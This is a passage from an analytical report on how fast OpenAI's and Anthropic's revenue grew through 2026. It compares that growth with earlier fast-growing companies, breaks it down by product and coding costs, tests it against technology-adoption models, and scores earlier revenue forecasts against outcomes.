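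However, OpenAI and Anthropic are also winners, which attract attention because they outgrew dozens of other model developers, so it is fairer to compare them with the fastest companies of earlier periods. Adding the two labs together reduces the advantage of hindsight, because it no longer matters which of them pulled ahead. Their combined run rate took 16 months to grow from $10 billion, around April 2025, to $100 billion, in August 2026. ByteDance, the fastest company in the table, took about three times as long, a smaller gap than in a comparison with companies that never reached $100 billion.

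### How much of the growth did investors pay for?

The labs have raised far more money than earlier start-ups. In April 2025, Every's *OpenAI Is a Once-in-a-lifetime Startup* (2025) described OpenAI's new $40 billion in funding as the largest sum a private company had ever raised. Sacra now estimates that OpenAI has raised about $178 billion in total and Anthropic about $125 billion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56–63 billion before fees. Facebook sold about $6.8 billion of new shares when it went public in 2012.

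Selling below cost with investors' money is a poor explanation for Anthropic's revenue growth in 2026, because its operations brought in more cash than they used. According to Sacra's figures, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, more than the total Sacra estimates it has ever raised, so it had not spent most of its investors' money. That money probably helped indirectly, since suppliers more readily reserve chips for a customer with large cash reserves.

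By contrast, OpenAI had operating losses of $10.1 billion in the second quarter and $10.9 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). FutureSearch puts Uber's total losses before it made a profit at $31.5 billion. OpenAI lost two-thirds of that amount in six months. From the second quarter to the third, OpenAI's revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its costs by $4.1 billion.

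Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of that spending went on research and how much on serving customers at a loss. A deliberately harsh lower limit for growth over the year is 1.3 times, rather than 2.6 times, if half of the third quarter's revenue depended on investors' money and none of the revenue a year earlier did. OpenAI would then have no lead over Meta, which averaged 1.4 times a year as its revenue rose from $10 billion to $100 billion.

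Such a large effect is unlikely. Uber also spent heavily to attract customers, but its revenue grew far more slowly than the labs', from $11.3 billion in 2018 to $44 billion in 2024, or about 25% a year. Still, of the three adjustments, only the one for capital could remove OpenAI's lead over the older companies, and it reduces Anthropic's lead only slightly.

### Which records have the labs broken?

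You and Bye wrote that both labs were growing about as fast as, or faster than, any company of their size in history. In percentage terms, that is right for Anthropic but overstates OpenAI's growth. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.6 times its revenue a year earlier, which was about $15 billion annualized. Nvidia had grown faster from a larger base. Its revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2024 was 3.6 times its revenue a year earlier, which was $29 billion annualized.

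Anthropic's best claim to the fastest growth at this size comes from 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was 3.6 times its revenue in the first, when it was running at $19 billion a year. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew to 2.5 times its starting level over its best two quarters at a similar size, in 2023. But Anthropic has been above $10 billion for less than a year, so its growth from that size can't yet be compared with Nvidia's over a full year.

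Its lead has also narrowed as it has grown:

| Pace at the start | Company | Growth over the next quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $46 billion a year | Anthropic | 47% |
| $54 billion a year | Nvidia | 34% |
| $68 billion a year | Anthropic | 19–28% (projected) |
| $72 billion a year | Nvidia | 22% |

The lower projection assumes that Anthropic's sales stay at October's level for the rest of the year, and the higher one assumes that they keep growing as they did from July to October. Either way, Anthropic is now growing about as fast as Nvidia did when it was this size.

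Which company grew fastest depends on the milestone. Moderna's revenue grew from $1 billion to $10 billion faster than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Among the companies compared here, ByteDance grew fastest from $10 billion to $100 billion in recognized revenue, but Anthropic will probably break that record in 2027.

The labs' revenue growth in dollars is far below the record. Anthropic's revenue was $32.5 billion higher in the 12 months to September 2026 than in the previous 12. Nvidia's revenue rose by $85 billion in its latest fiscal year, to the $215 billion that Tunguz cites. Amazon added $106 billion in 2020, when people shopped from home, and ExxonMobil added $128 billion in 2022, mostly because oil and gas prices rose.

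Tunguz wrote that Anthropic had added $10 billion in revenue in a single month, twice the yearly pace of the data company Databricks. That figure was annualized, so the month's actual sales had risen by about $0.8 billion. Anthropic's largest quarterly increase in recognized revenue was $6.8 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia added $10.3 billion in the quarter that Heimer described.

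## Which products account for the growth?

Customers who pay by usage accounted for nearly four-fifths of Anthropic's growth up to the third quarter of 2026. Business customers accounted for about three-quarters of OpenAI's growth in that quarter. Coding probably accounts for between a third and 70% of the two labs' combined recent growth. Neither lab publishes a figure for coding, so this range depends on a market survey and several assumptions.

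### Anthropic: use and subscriptions

Anthropic divides its revenue into consumption revenue, which depends on how much customers use, and subscriptions. In the first nine months of 2026, consumption brought in $26.3 billion (79%) and subscriptions $6.9 billion (21%), according to Sacra. The Chinese technology site 极客公园, in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), took the earlier figures from the notes to Anthropic's accounts, and subtracting them from the nine-month totals gives the third-quarter figures.

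| Period | Consumption | Subscriptions | Subscriptions' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $3.8 billion | $0.8 billion | 17% |
| First half of 2026 | $13.1 billion | $3.2 billion | 20% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $13.2 billion | $3.7 billion | 22% |

Consumption revenue in the third quarter was $12.3 billion higher than in an average quarter of 2025, and subscription revenue was $3.5 billion higher. Consumption accounted for 78% of the growth, though subscriptions grew slightly faster in percentage terms.

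This split shows little about who the customers are. Subscriptions include personal plans and business seats, and Anthropic does not separate them, so we know only that personal plans bring in less than 22% of revenue. Programmers can pay for Claude Code by subscription or by the token, so coding revenue falls into both categories.

Anthropic discloses how much it sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These sales rose from 11% of its revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. They helped Anthropic outgrow its rivals in 2024 and 2025, but this year direct sales have grown about as fast as sales through the cloud companies.

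### OpenAI: businesses and consumers

OpenAI's figures come from remarks by its finance chief, Sarah Friar. At the start of 2026, about 60% of revenue came from consumers and 40% from businesses, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's reporting. In November, Friar said that business revenue had doubled from the second quarter to the third, that consumer revenue had risen 20%, and that each now made up half of the total, according to 孙's *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (2026). Together with the third quarter's $10 billion in revenue, these figures are enough to calculate how much each contributed to the growth.

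| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Increase | Share of growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business | $2.5 billion | $5.0 billion | $2.5 billion | 75% |
| Consumer | $4.2 billion | $5.0 billion | $0.8 billion | 25% |
| Total | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion | $3.3 billion | |

The calculated total for the second quarter matches the $6.7 billion in Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, so Friar's statements are at least consistent with each other. They imply that businesses supplied 37% of revenue in the second quarter, slightly less than at the start of the year, and that the shift towards business customers happened almost entirely over the summer. Friar had expected businesses to supply half of revenue only at the end of 2026, but told shareholders in mid-August that they already supplied more than half.

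The Straits Times attributed OpenAI's recovery to new models, steep price cuts and a greater focus on agents. Friar said OpenAI's sales to small and medium-sized businesses grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six combined, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026).

On the consumer side, OpenAI had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September, 22 million more than three months earlier. Advertising in ChatGPT reached $1 billion of annualized revenue by the end of August, less than 200 days after it started. That was only about 2% of OpenAI's run rate and perhaps 4% of its growth since the end of 2025. Anthropic has no advertising business, as Rijo noted.

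OpenAI does not disclose how much of its business revenue comes from seats, from Codex, or from the API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. 孙 relayed a report that demand for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and image models had raised API sales, but gave no amount. The only figure for Codex is still Sacra's estimate of $1 billion for January.

### What an hour of coding costs

A lab that charges by use can earn more from the same customers if they give its models longer tasks. The example below uses autumn 2026 prices for Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's more expensive models: $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Input that the model has recently processed costs only $0.25 per million tokens, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), because Anthropic can keep it in a cache instead of processing it again.

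This example uses invented quantities but real prices. A programmer asks a model a 1,000-token question, including some pasted code, and gets a 500-token answer. The programmer then gives an agent a job that takes an hour. The agent calls the model 150 times to read files, edit them, run tests and respond to errors. The model keeps no record of earlier calls, so each call has to include the work so far, which averages 80,000 tokens. The input totals 12 million tokens, 95% of them repeated from earlier calls.

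| | Chat answer | Hour-long coding task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New input | 1,000 tokens, $0.01 | 600,000 tokens, $6.00 |
| Repeated input | none | 11.4 million tokens, $2.85 |
| Output | 500 tokens, $0.025 | 150,000 tokens, $7.50 |
| Total | $0.035 | $16.35 |

The coding task costs about 470 times as much as the answer. Without the cache discount, the task would cost $127.50, and far fewer people would run it.

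Twenty such questions every working day would cost the programmer's employer about $15 a month, while four such tasks a day would cost about $1,370, without a new user or contract. Spending by Anthropic's customers shows a similar gap. In the third quarter, Claude Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, as 极客公园 reported from the prospectus. The top 5% of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500.

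Working hours don't limit this spending, because one person can run several agents at once. Flat subscriptions bring in less of it, because a subscriber on Anthropic's $20 plan pays nothing extra for longer tasks until they reach the plan's limit. They then have to buy extra usage, move to a $100 or $200 plan, or stop.

Cheaper models reduce the labs' revenue unless customers run more tasks. Anthropic states in its prospectus that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A customer who switches has to run two-thirds more tasks to spend the same amount. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a test of complex software tasks, at about a fifth of the cost per task, so a customer would have to run about five times as many tasks to spend the same amount. However, AllMind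 noted that recent Claude models divide the same text into about 30% more tokens, which raises the bill even when the listed price stays the same.

Token counts are therefore a poor guide to revenue. In mid-August, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Yet Anthropic's revenue run rate was far above OpenAI's at the time.

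### How much of the growth is coding?

Claude Code sets a lower limit for Anthropic. Its run rate rose by at least $1.25 billion between the start of 2026 and 12 February, while the whole company's rose from about $9 billion to $14 billion:

Claude Code's share of growth = at least 1.25 ÷ 5 = 25%

This leaves out everyone who writes code with Claude through Cursor, GitHub Copilot or a company's in-house tools. It also covers only six weeks, because Anthropic has not published a figure for Claude Code since.

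In November 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 people who make technology decisions at American companies. Menlo estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spend on language models, up from 12% in 2023, and 54% of what they spend on models for coding. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits if people believe that Anthropic leads its market. The survey is also more than a year old and covers only one country.

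The two market shares can be combined:

Coding's share of Anthropic's business revenue = 54% × coding's share of all business spending on models ÷ 40%

If we assume coding makes up 40% of business spending on models, it makes up 54% of Anthropic's business revenue. If we assume 60%, it makes up 81%. Menlo has an interest in Anthropic, but this matters less here because the formula uses only the ratio of Anthropic's two shares. If Menlo overstated both by the same proportion, the result would not change.

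Businesses supply roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, an analyst told Morningstar. If the other 20% involves no coding, the lower figure falls to 43%, and coding's share of Anthropic's total revenue would be between 43% and 81%.

That is a share of the level, but for Anthropic the share of the growth is almost the same, because its run rate grew about ninefold in the first ten months of 2026 and most of its revenue is therefore new. Suppose coding rose from 50% of revenue to 60% over that time. With the starting run rate set at 1 and the final one at 9:

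Coding's share of growth = (60% × 9 − 50% × 1) ÷ (9 − 1) = 61%

The evidence for OpenAI is much thinner. Codex had reached about $1 billion by January 2026, when OpenAI's run rate was about $16 billion higher than a year earlier, so Codex supplied only about 6% of that year's growth. Its share has almost certainly risen since. 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026) reported that Friar named coding, cybersecurity products and Dots (OpenAI's assistant agents) as sources of the growth in business revenue.

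Coding would account for 19–51% of OpenAI's third-quarter growth if it supplied 25–60% of the growth in business revenue and 0–25% of the growth in consumer revenue, which includes ChatGPT subscriptions that some people buy to use Codex. The 25–60% and 0–25% ranges are guesses, and only OpenAI could provide the actual figures.

| | Growth in revenue, second to third quarter of 2026 | Coding's share | Growth from coding |
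| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $5.4 billion | 43–81% | $2.3–4.4 billion |
| OpenAI | $3.3 billion | 19–51% | $0.6–1.7 billion |
| Both | $8.7 billion | 34–70% | $3.0–6.1 billion |

You and Bye suggested that growth accelerated in early 2026 because coding agents became good enough for serious work around the release of Opus 4.5. The upper half of the range fits that explanation best. But even at the top of the range, the labs' non-coding revenue rose by $2.6 billion in one quarter, or more than $10 billion at an annual rate.

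### Growth outside coding

Consumer ChatGPT is the largest part of that growth for which there is a figure. Its revenue rose by about $0.8 billion in the third quarter, and most of its users are not programmers. There are many examples from professional work outside software, but very few have revenue figures.

The best candidate is Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that reads files, operates other programs and carries out tasks with many steps. Anthropic released a preview in January 2026 and says in its prospectus that people adopted it faster than Claude Code at the same age. Claude Code had a run rate of $1 billion after nine months, an age Cowork reached in October. If Cowork's revenue grew in line with its adoption, it was earning somewhat more than $1 billion a year by then, or between 1% and 2% of Anthropic's total. It may well have earned less, since office workers who don't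 code spend little on Claude. In September, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat product, which will make Cowork's revenue harder to isolate.

In finance and consulting, Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. If all 470,000 used it and spent $75 a month, the upper limit for people who do not code, Anthropic would earn $423 million a year. That would be a large contract for business software, but only about half a percent of Anthropic's run rate. PwC has reported using Claude to cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, which suggests that such work could be valuable but does not show how much anyone pays for it.

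Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, shifted much of its spending on models from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Legal software companies buy a meaningful amount of model use, but a switch like this doesn't add to the two labs' combined revenue.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a revenue figure for customer service. When a retailer builds a support bot on Claude, Anthropic counts the retailer's payments as consumption revenue, together with those of other customers. There is better evidence that security is a source of growth, because OpenAI's finance chief named it as one, but it overlaps with coding. For example, Claude Security searches a company's code for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes.

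Scientific research is probably the smallest of these markets. Anthropic does not report revenue from it separately. In September it described an internal project in which about 950 agents searched biological data for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens. At Fable 5.1's list prices without caching, that would cost between $2,100 (all input tokens) and $10,500 (all output tokens). A pharmaceutical company could easily afford that, but even at the higher price Anthropic would have to sell about 95,000 such projects a year to make $1 billion in revenue.

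### The whole generative AI market

Exponential View, a research firm and newsletter, estimated total generative AI revenue at about $175 billion a year in June 2026, with double counting removed (cited in You and Bye).

OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $55 billion at the end of March and $105 billion in mid-August. If it grew steadily between those dates, it was $80–85 billion in the second half of June, a little under half of the market. The comparison is rough because the two labs count cloud sales differently.

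Most of the remaining $90 billion or so must come from large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft, which sell AI as part of much bigger businesses, and from companies that build applications on other firms' models. Other specialist model developers cannot account for most of it, since You and Bye found that each was earning less than $1 billion a year. Some of the remaining revenue also comes from coding, including GitHub Copilot and the part of Cursor's revenue that it did not pay to the labs.

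## Did growth exceed what adoption theory and forecasters expected?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has grown several times faster than the standard model of technology adoption implies. It has also exceeded most forecasts published before 2026, including forecasts by people who expected AI to match human workers within a few years. Forecasts made during 2026 have a mixed record, and several recent ones look too high.

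### How new products spread

In 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches published a study of how American farmers took up hybrid corn, which gave better harvests but required them to buy new seed every year. In each state, hybrid corn's share of corn land followed an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and levelling off when few farmers remained to switch. Griliches described it with a logistic curve:

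Share of land = K ÷ (1 + e^(−a − bt))

K is the final share, t is time in years, a sets the starting date and b sets the speed. The speed depended largely on how much the new seed added to farmers' profits. In Iowa, hybrids went from about 10% of corn land to about 90% in four years. Some southern states started roughly a decade later and took longer.

The sociologist Everett Rogers sorted people by how early they adopt an innovation. The first 2.5% are innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the next 34% the late majority, and the last 16% laggards. Rogers set these boundaries by convention, so they describe an S-curve but don't predict how fast it rises. Analysts often treat 15–20% adoption as the point where the mainstream starts to follow, according to *Ten things I'm thinking about AI* (2025).

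In 1969, Frank Bass, who taught marketing, put the idea into an equation that companies still use to forecast sales:

dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

- N is the number of people who have adopted the product so far.
- M is the number who will ever adopt it, so M − N is the number still to come.
- dN/dt is the number of new adopters per year.
- p is the yearly rate at which the remaining people adopt for reasons unrelated to other users, such as advertising.
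- q is the strength of imitation. Multiplied by N/M, the share who have already adopted, it gives the extra adoption that comes from word of mouth.

The management site 12manage gives average values of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. These come from *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), which combined 213 applications of such models from 15 articles.

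Suppose 100 million people will eventually adopt a product. At launch nobody has it, so people adopt it at a rate of 0.03 × 100 million = 3 million a year. Four years later 23.3 million people have it and 76.7 million have yet to adopt it, so the rate is (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.233) × 76.7 million = 9.1 million a year.

| Years since launch | Adopters | Compared with a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
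| 1 | 3.6 million | |
| 2 | 8.5 million | 2.4 times |
| 3 | 15.1 million | 1.8 times |
| 4 | 23.3 million | 1.5 times |
| 5 | 33.1 million | 1.4 times |
| 6 | 43.9 million | 1.3 times |

While most of the market has yet to adopt, imitation alone multiplies the number of adopters by about e^q each year, which is 1.46 when q is 0.38. So the q needed to sustain a given growth rate is roughly the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The next table shows the q needed for each growth rate, assuming that revenue rises in proportion to the number of adopters.

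| | Growth per year | q needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical product | 1.46 times | 0.38 |
| Hybrid corn in Iowa, at low shares | about 3 times | 1.1 |
| OpenAI, end of 2023 to September 2026 | 3.2 times | 1.2 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together, 2025 | 4.7 times | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Epoch AI's trend | 10 times | 2.3 |

OpenAI's revenue has grown about as fast as hybrid corn spread in Iowa. Both products allow a small trial, since a farmer could plant the seed in one field and a programmer can try a coding tool for $20. To match Anthropic's revenue growth, the Bass model of adoption would need an imitation coefficient (q) twice that of hybrid corn in Iowa and six times the typical value.

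### High percentages from a tiny base

A new product can show very high percentage growth even if it is spreading slowly, because the starting number is small. In the example above, which uses ordinary values of p and q, about 250,000 people have adopted the product after one month and 3.9 million a year later, 15 times as many. Most of that growth comes from a steady inflow of people who would have bought the product regardless of how many others had.

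The effect of a small base fades quickly. If the same number of customers arrives every year, the total doubles in the second year and grows by half in the third. Anthropic's run rate grew about 11-fold in 2024, ninefold in 2025 and ninefold again in the first ten months of 2026. A small base may explain much of the 2024 growth, but a steady inflow of customers cannot explain the growth that followed.

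Even a very high q cannot sustain tenfold growth for long. With q at 2.3 and p close to zero, adoption rises from 1% of the market to 9% after one year, 50% after two and 91% after three. A product can grow nearly tenfold for three years in a row only if it starts at around 0.01% of its final market. Anthropic's run rate was $87 million in January 2024, so to grow that way it would need a final market worth about $900 billion a year. That is large, but only about 2% of what the world pays its knowledge workers.

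That figure is not a reliable forecast, because fitting such curves to early data works badly. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* found that estimates for twelve innovations kept changing as more data were added. The textbook chapter *Product Adoption and Diffusion* notes that stable estimates require data from the sales peak, when the model is no longer needed.

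### Counting customers is different from counting money

The Bass model predicts how many people adopt a product for the first time. That is close to predicting revenue for a refrigerator, since most households buy one and keep it for years. For a product that customers pay for by use, revenue also depends on how much each one spends:

Growth in revenue = growth in customers × growth in spending per customer

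If the number of customers grows by the typical factor of 1.46 in a year and each spends 6.8 times as much as before, revenue grows tenfold, even though the number of customers is still following an ordinary S-curve. This is plausible for Anthropic, whose existing customers increased their spending about ninefold in a year. So although Anthropic's revenue growth was unusual, comparing it with the Bass model cannot show whether AI is spreading to new customers unusually fast.

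Economists have had this problem with older technologies. *Technology Diffusion* (2022), a review chapter, warns that data on whether a country has a technology do not capture how intensively people there use it. When Comin, Hobijn and Rovito included intensity of use in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, they found that technologies no longer followed a logistic curve. Use can keep growing long after adoption. A household gets its first telephone line only once, for example, but it can make more calls every year for decades.

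*The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) describes how researchers have extended the Bass model to include price changes and successive generations of a product. The extension for successive generations suits AI models better than the original Bass model does, because a much better AI model may start its own S-curve of adoption.

### Why earlier technologies took decades

The best-known example of slow adoption is the electric motor. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. Growing from 5% to 50% in 20 years means growing about 12% a year.

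Factory owners had practical reasons to delay switching from steam to electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The big gains came from giving every machine its own motor, which allowed owners to arrange the machines in the order of the work and put them in cheaper single-storey buildings. Few owners would tear down a working factory to do this, so they often made the change only when they built a new one.

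Studies of more technologies also show long delays. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter delays for newer technologies. *How do new technologies diffuse* extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. It put the average delay at 41 years and also found that delays had shortened.

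These averages are a poor guide to how quickly companies will pay for AI. They measure how long a technology takes to reach a country, and they include poor countries that waited decades for railways or telephones. Anyone with an internet connection in a country where the labs operate can buy access to a new AI model on the day it comes out. The factories David studied are a closer comparison, because their owners could buy motors long before most of them did.

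### AI as a "normal technology"

In April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, the most prominent recent argument for slow change. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to unfold over decades, even if it proves transformative.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into steps, and *Lab vs. Life* counts four. First, researchers invent a method, such as a new way to train models. Second, developers turn it into a product. Third, people and companies choose to use the product. Fourth, organizations change their procedures, job descriptions and rules to get the full benefit. A breakthrough in the lab directly speeds up only the first step. The last step moves only as fast as organizations and laws can change, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays in fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as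 medicine.

They also distrust benchmarks as a guide to economic effects. Passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job, much of which involves dealing with clients, working with missing information and taking responsibility for errors. They distrust user counts too. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

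That last point makes revenue a relevant test, because revenue rises when people use AI more intensively. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $10 billion when the essay appeared, and $131 billion eighteen months later. If light use was good evidence that AI was spreading slowly, this increase should count as evidence against it.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have replied publicly to the 2026 revenue figures. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they stress that the logic of a technology is a poor basis for predicting its effects on society, because those effects depend on how people and the technology interact in complicated ways. A defender of their view could point out that much of the revenue comes from programming, where one employee can start using a tool without waiting for the organization to change. A defender could also point out that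 $131 billion is only about 0.3% of the world's spending on knowledge workers, so AI could still be as early in its adoption as electric motors were in the 1880s.

Both replies are reasonable, but they narrow the claim. In David's history, factories were slow both to buy motors and to reorganize around them. Buyers of AI have been much quicker to spend. Someone who still expects decades of delay must think nearly all of it will come in the fourth step, where companies rearrange their work. Revenue cannot test that, since a company can spend heavily on AI while keeping its old procedures. But revenue growth is evidence against the broader claim that slow organizations will keep AI revenue small for many years.

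### Forecasts that were too low

Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey about AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior people in AI, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

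Part of this error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's August 2024 revenue. The correct figure for December was about $6.4 billion. Starting from that figure would not have removed the whole error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. The same people were nearly right about FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and slightly too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, so their mistake about revenue did not reflect general pessimism about AI.

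Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, had predicted about $17 billion. For December 2026, Cotra gave a median of $110 billion for the same three companies, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed the median by October. Cotra described $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the $30.5 billion that Cotra used for 2025. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion, so the stated growth rate may prove more accurate than the $110 billion median.

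The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, imagined AI automating its own development and becoming superhuman during 2027. Its *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company would have revenue of $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. The forecast started from OpenAI's growth in 2024, slowed it a little each year, and assumed that agents able to work like remote employees would attract high-paying customers. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion. If Anthropic's sales in the last quarter of 2026 are between October's level and what their recent trend implies, its 2026 revenue will be $53–55 billion, about a fifth above the projected $45 billion.

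AI capabilities have advanced more slowly than the same scenario predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. An August revision, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), raised this to 70–90%. The labs have therefore earned more than the scenario projected, with models that improved more slowly than it assumed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies would take years to pay for capabilities that already existed.

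FutureSearch made a more cautious forecast in May 2025. Its median for OpenAI was $39 billion of ARR by the middle of 2027, with an 80% interval from $11 billion to $70 billion. OpenAI passed the median in August 2026, almost a year early. The forecast included only $3.7 billion from agents and nothing from AI software engineers. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) also describes a scenario in which OpenAI reaches $100 billion by the same date, which required assuming that agents would supply two-thirds of its revenue. That mix looks more like Anthropic's in 2026, when coding supplied somewhere between 43% and 81% of revenue.

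People inside the industry did no better. *Cerebral valley conference ai anonymous survey* found that more than 300 founders, investors and other guests at an AI conference in late 2025 gave a median forecast of $30 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2026. In October 2025, Anthropic was aiming to nearly triple its annualized revenue in 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026). Early in 2026, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic was planning for at most fourfold growth and OpenAI for about 2.2-fold growth.

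Azeem Azhar of Exponential View said in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript* that revenue across the generative AI market was growing about as fast in summer 2026 as in December 2025, a finding that surprised the firm.

### Forecasts that were too high

In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extrapolated recent growth to a revenue run rate of $100 billion from AI at a single large technology company around the middle of 2026. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged revenue to be well behind this, citing spring figures of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19–20 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic's run rate had risen to about $57 billion by the end of June, still well short of $100 billion. The two companies' combined run rate passed $100 billion in August.

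OpenAI has repeatedly missed its own goals. It fell short of several monthly sales targets in early 2026 as Anthropic won business from programmers and large companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). In the autumn, its results were nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Yet its run rate had grown 2.4-fold since the end of 2025, slightly more than the 2.2-fold growth it had budgeted. Either OpenAI raised its expectations during the year, or its sales targets were more ambitious than its budget from the start.

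ChatGPT also missed OpenAI's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, while the labs' revenue that year was nearly double what forecasters expected. This is consistent with spending per customer being a bigger surprise than the number of users.

OpenAI's advertising revenue was also lower than expected. According to FutureSearch's *What will OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue be as of December 31, 2026*, the company had projected $2.5 billion for 2026. By the end of August, it was earning about $83 million a month from ads. Even if it averaged twice that for the rest of the year, the last four months would bring in less than $0.7 billion, and the year's total would be at most about half the projection.

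Outside forecasters have also been too optimistic since the summer. In August, the AI Futures Project predicted revenue from model capabilities instead of the number of adopters. It found that annualized revenue at the leading lab had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and was rising by about 15 points a year. It expected some slowing, so it used growth of 5–7 times a year for Anthropic. From the end of July to the end of October, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew at a pace of only 2.4 times a year.

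A newer forecast by FutureSearch assumed that OpenAI's run rate would be $63–68 billion at the end of 2026 and about $95 billion by June 2027. To reach that 2026 range, OpenAI would have to add at least $13 billion in December alone, after adding almost nothing in the previous two months.

### The forecasts side by side

The table uses annualized revenue throughout. It converts the labs' growth plans into dollars by applying them to each lab's run rate at the end of 2025.

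| Forecast | When made | Predicted | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner, one large company | June 2024 | $100 billion in mid-2026 | Too high: about $57 billion at Anthropic |
| Survey of 421 people, three labs | around the end of 2024 | $16 billion at the end of 2025 | Too low: $30.4 billion |
| AI Futures Project, leading lab | April 2025 | $18 billion at the end of 2025 | Slightly low: about $20 billion |
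| AI Futures Project, leading lab | April 2025 | $55 billion in 2026 | Too low: $81 billion in October |
| FutureSearch, OpenAI | May 2025 | $39 billion in mid-2027 | Too low: $40 billion in August 2026 |
| Conference guests, OpenAI | late 2025 | $30 billion at the end of 2026 | Too low: $50 billion in November |
| OpenAI's budget | by early 2026 | 2.2 times, or $46 billion | Slightly low: $50 billion in November |
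| Anthropic's plan | by early 2026 | 4 times or less, or $36 billion | Too low: $81 billion in October |
| Epoch AI, Anthropic catches OpenAI | early 2026 | August 2026, at $43 billion | Too late: March or early April, at about $25 billion |
| Cotra, three labs | early 2026 | $110 billion in December 2026 | Low so far: $131 billion in October for two labs |
| *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Anthropic | August 2026 | growth of 5–7 times a year | High so far: 2.4 times a year |
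| OpenAI's internal projection | by autumn 2026 | about $62 billion in November | Too high: $50 billion |
| FutureSearch, OpenAI | autumn 2026 | $63–68 billion at the end of 2026 | Probably too high: $50 billion in November |

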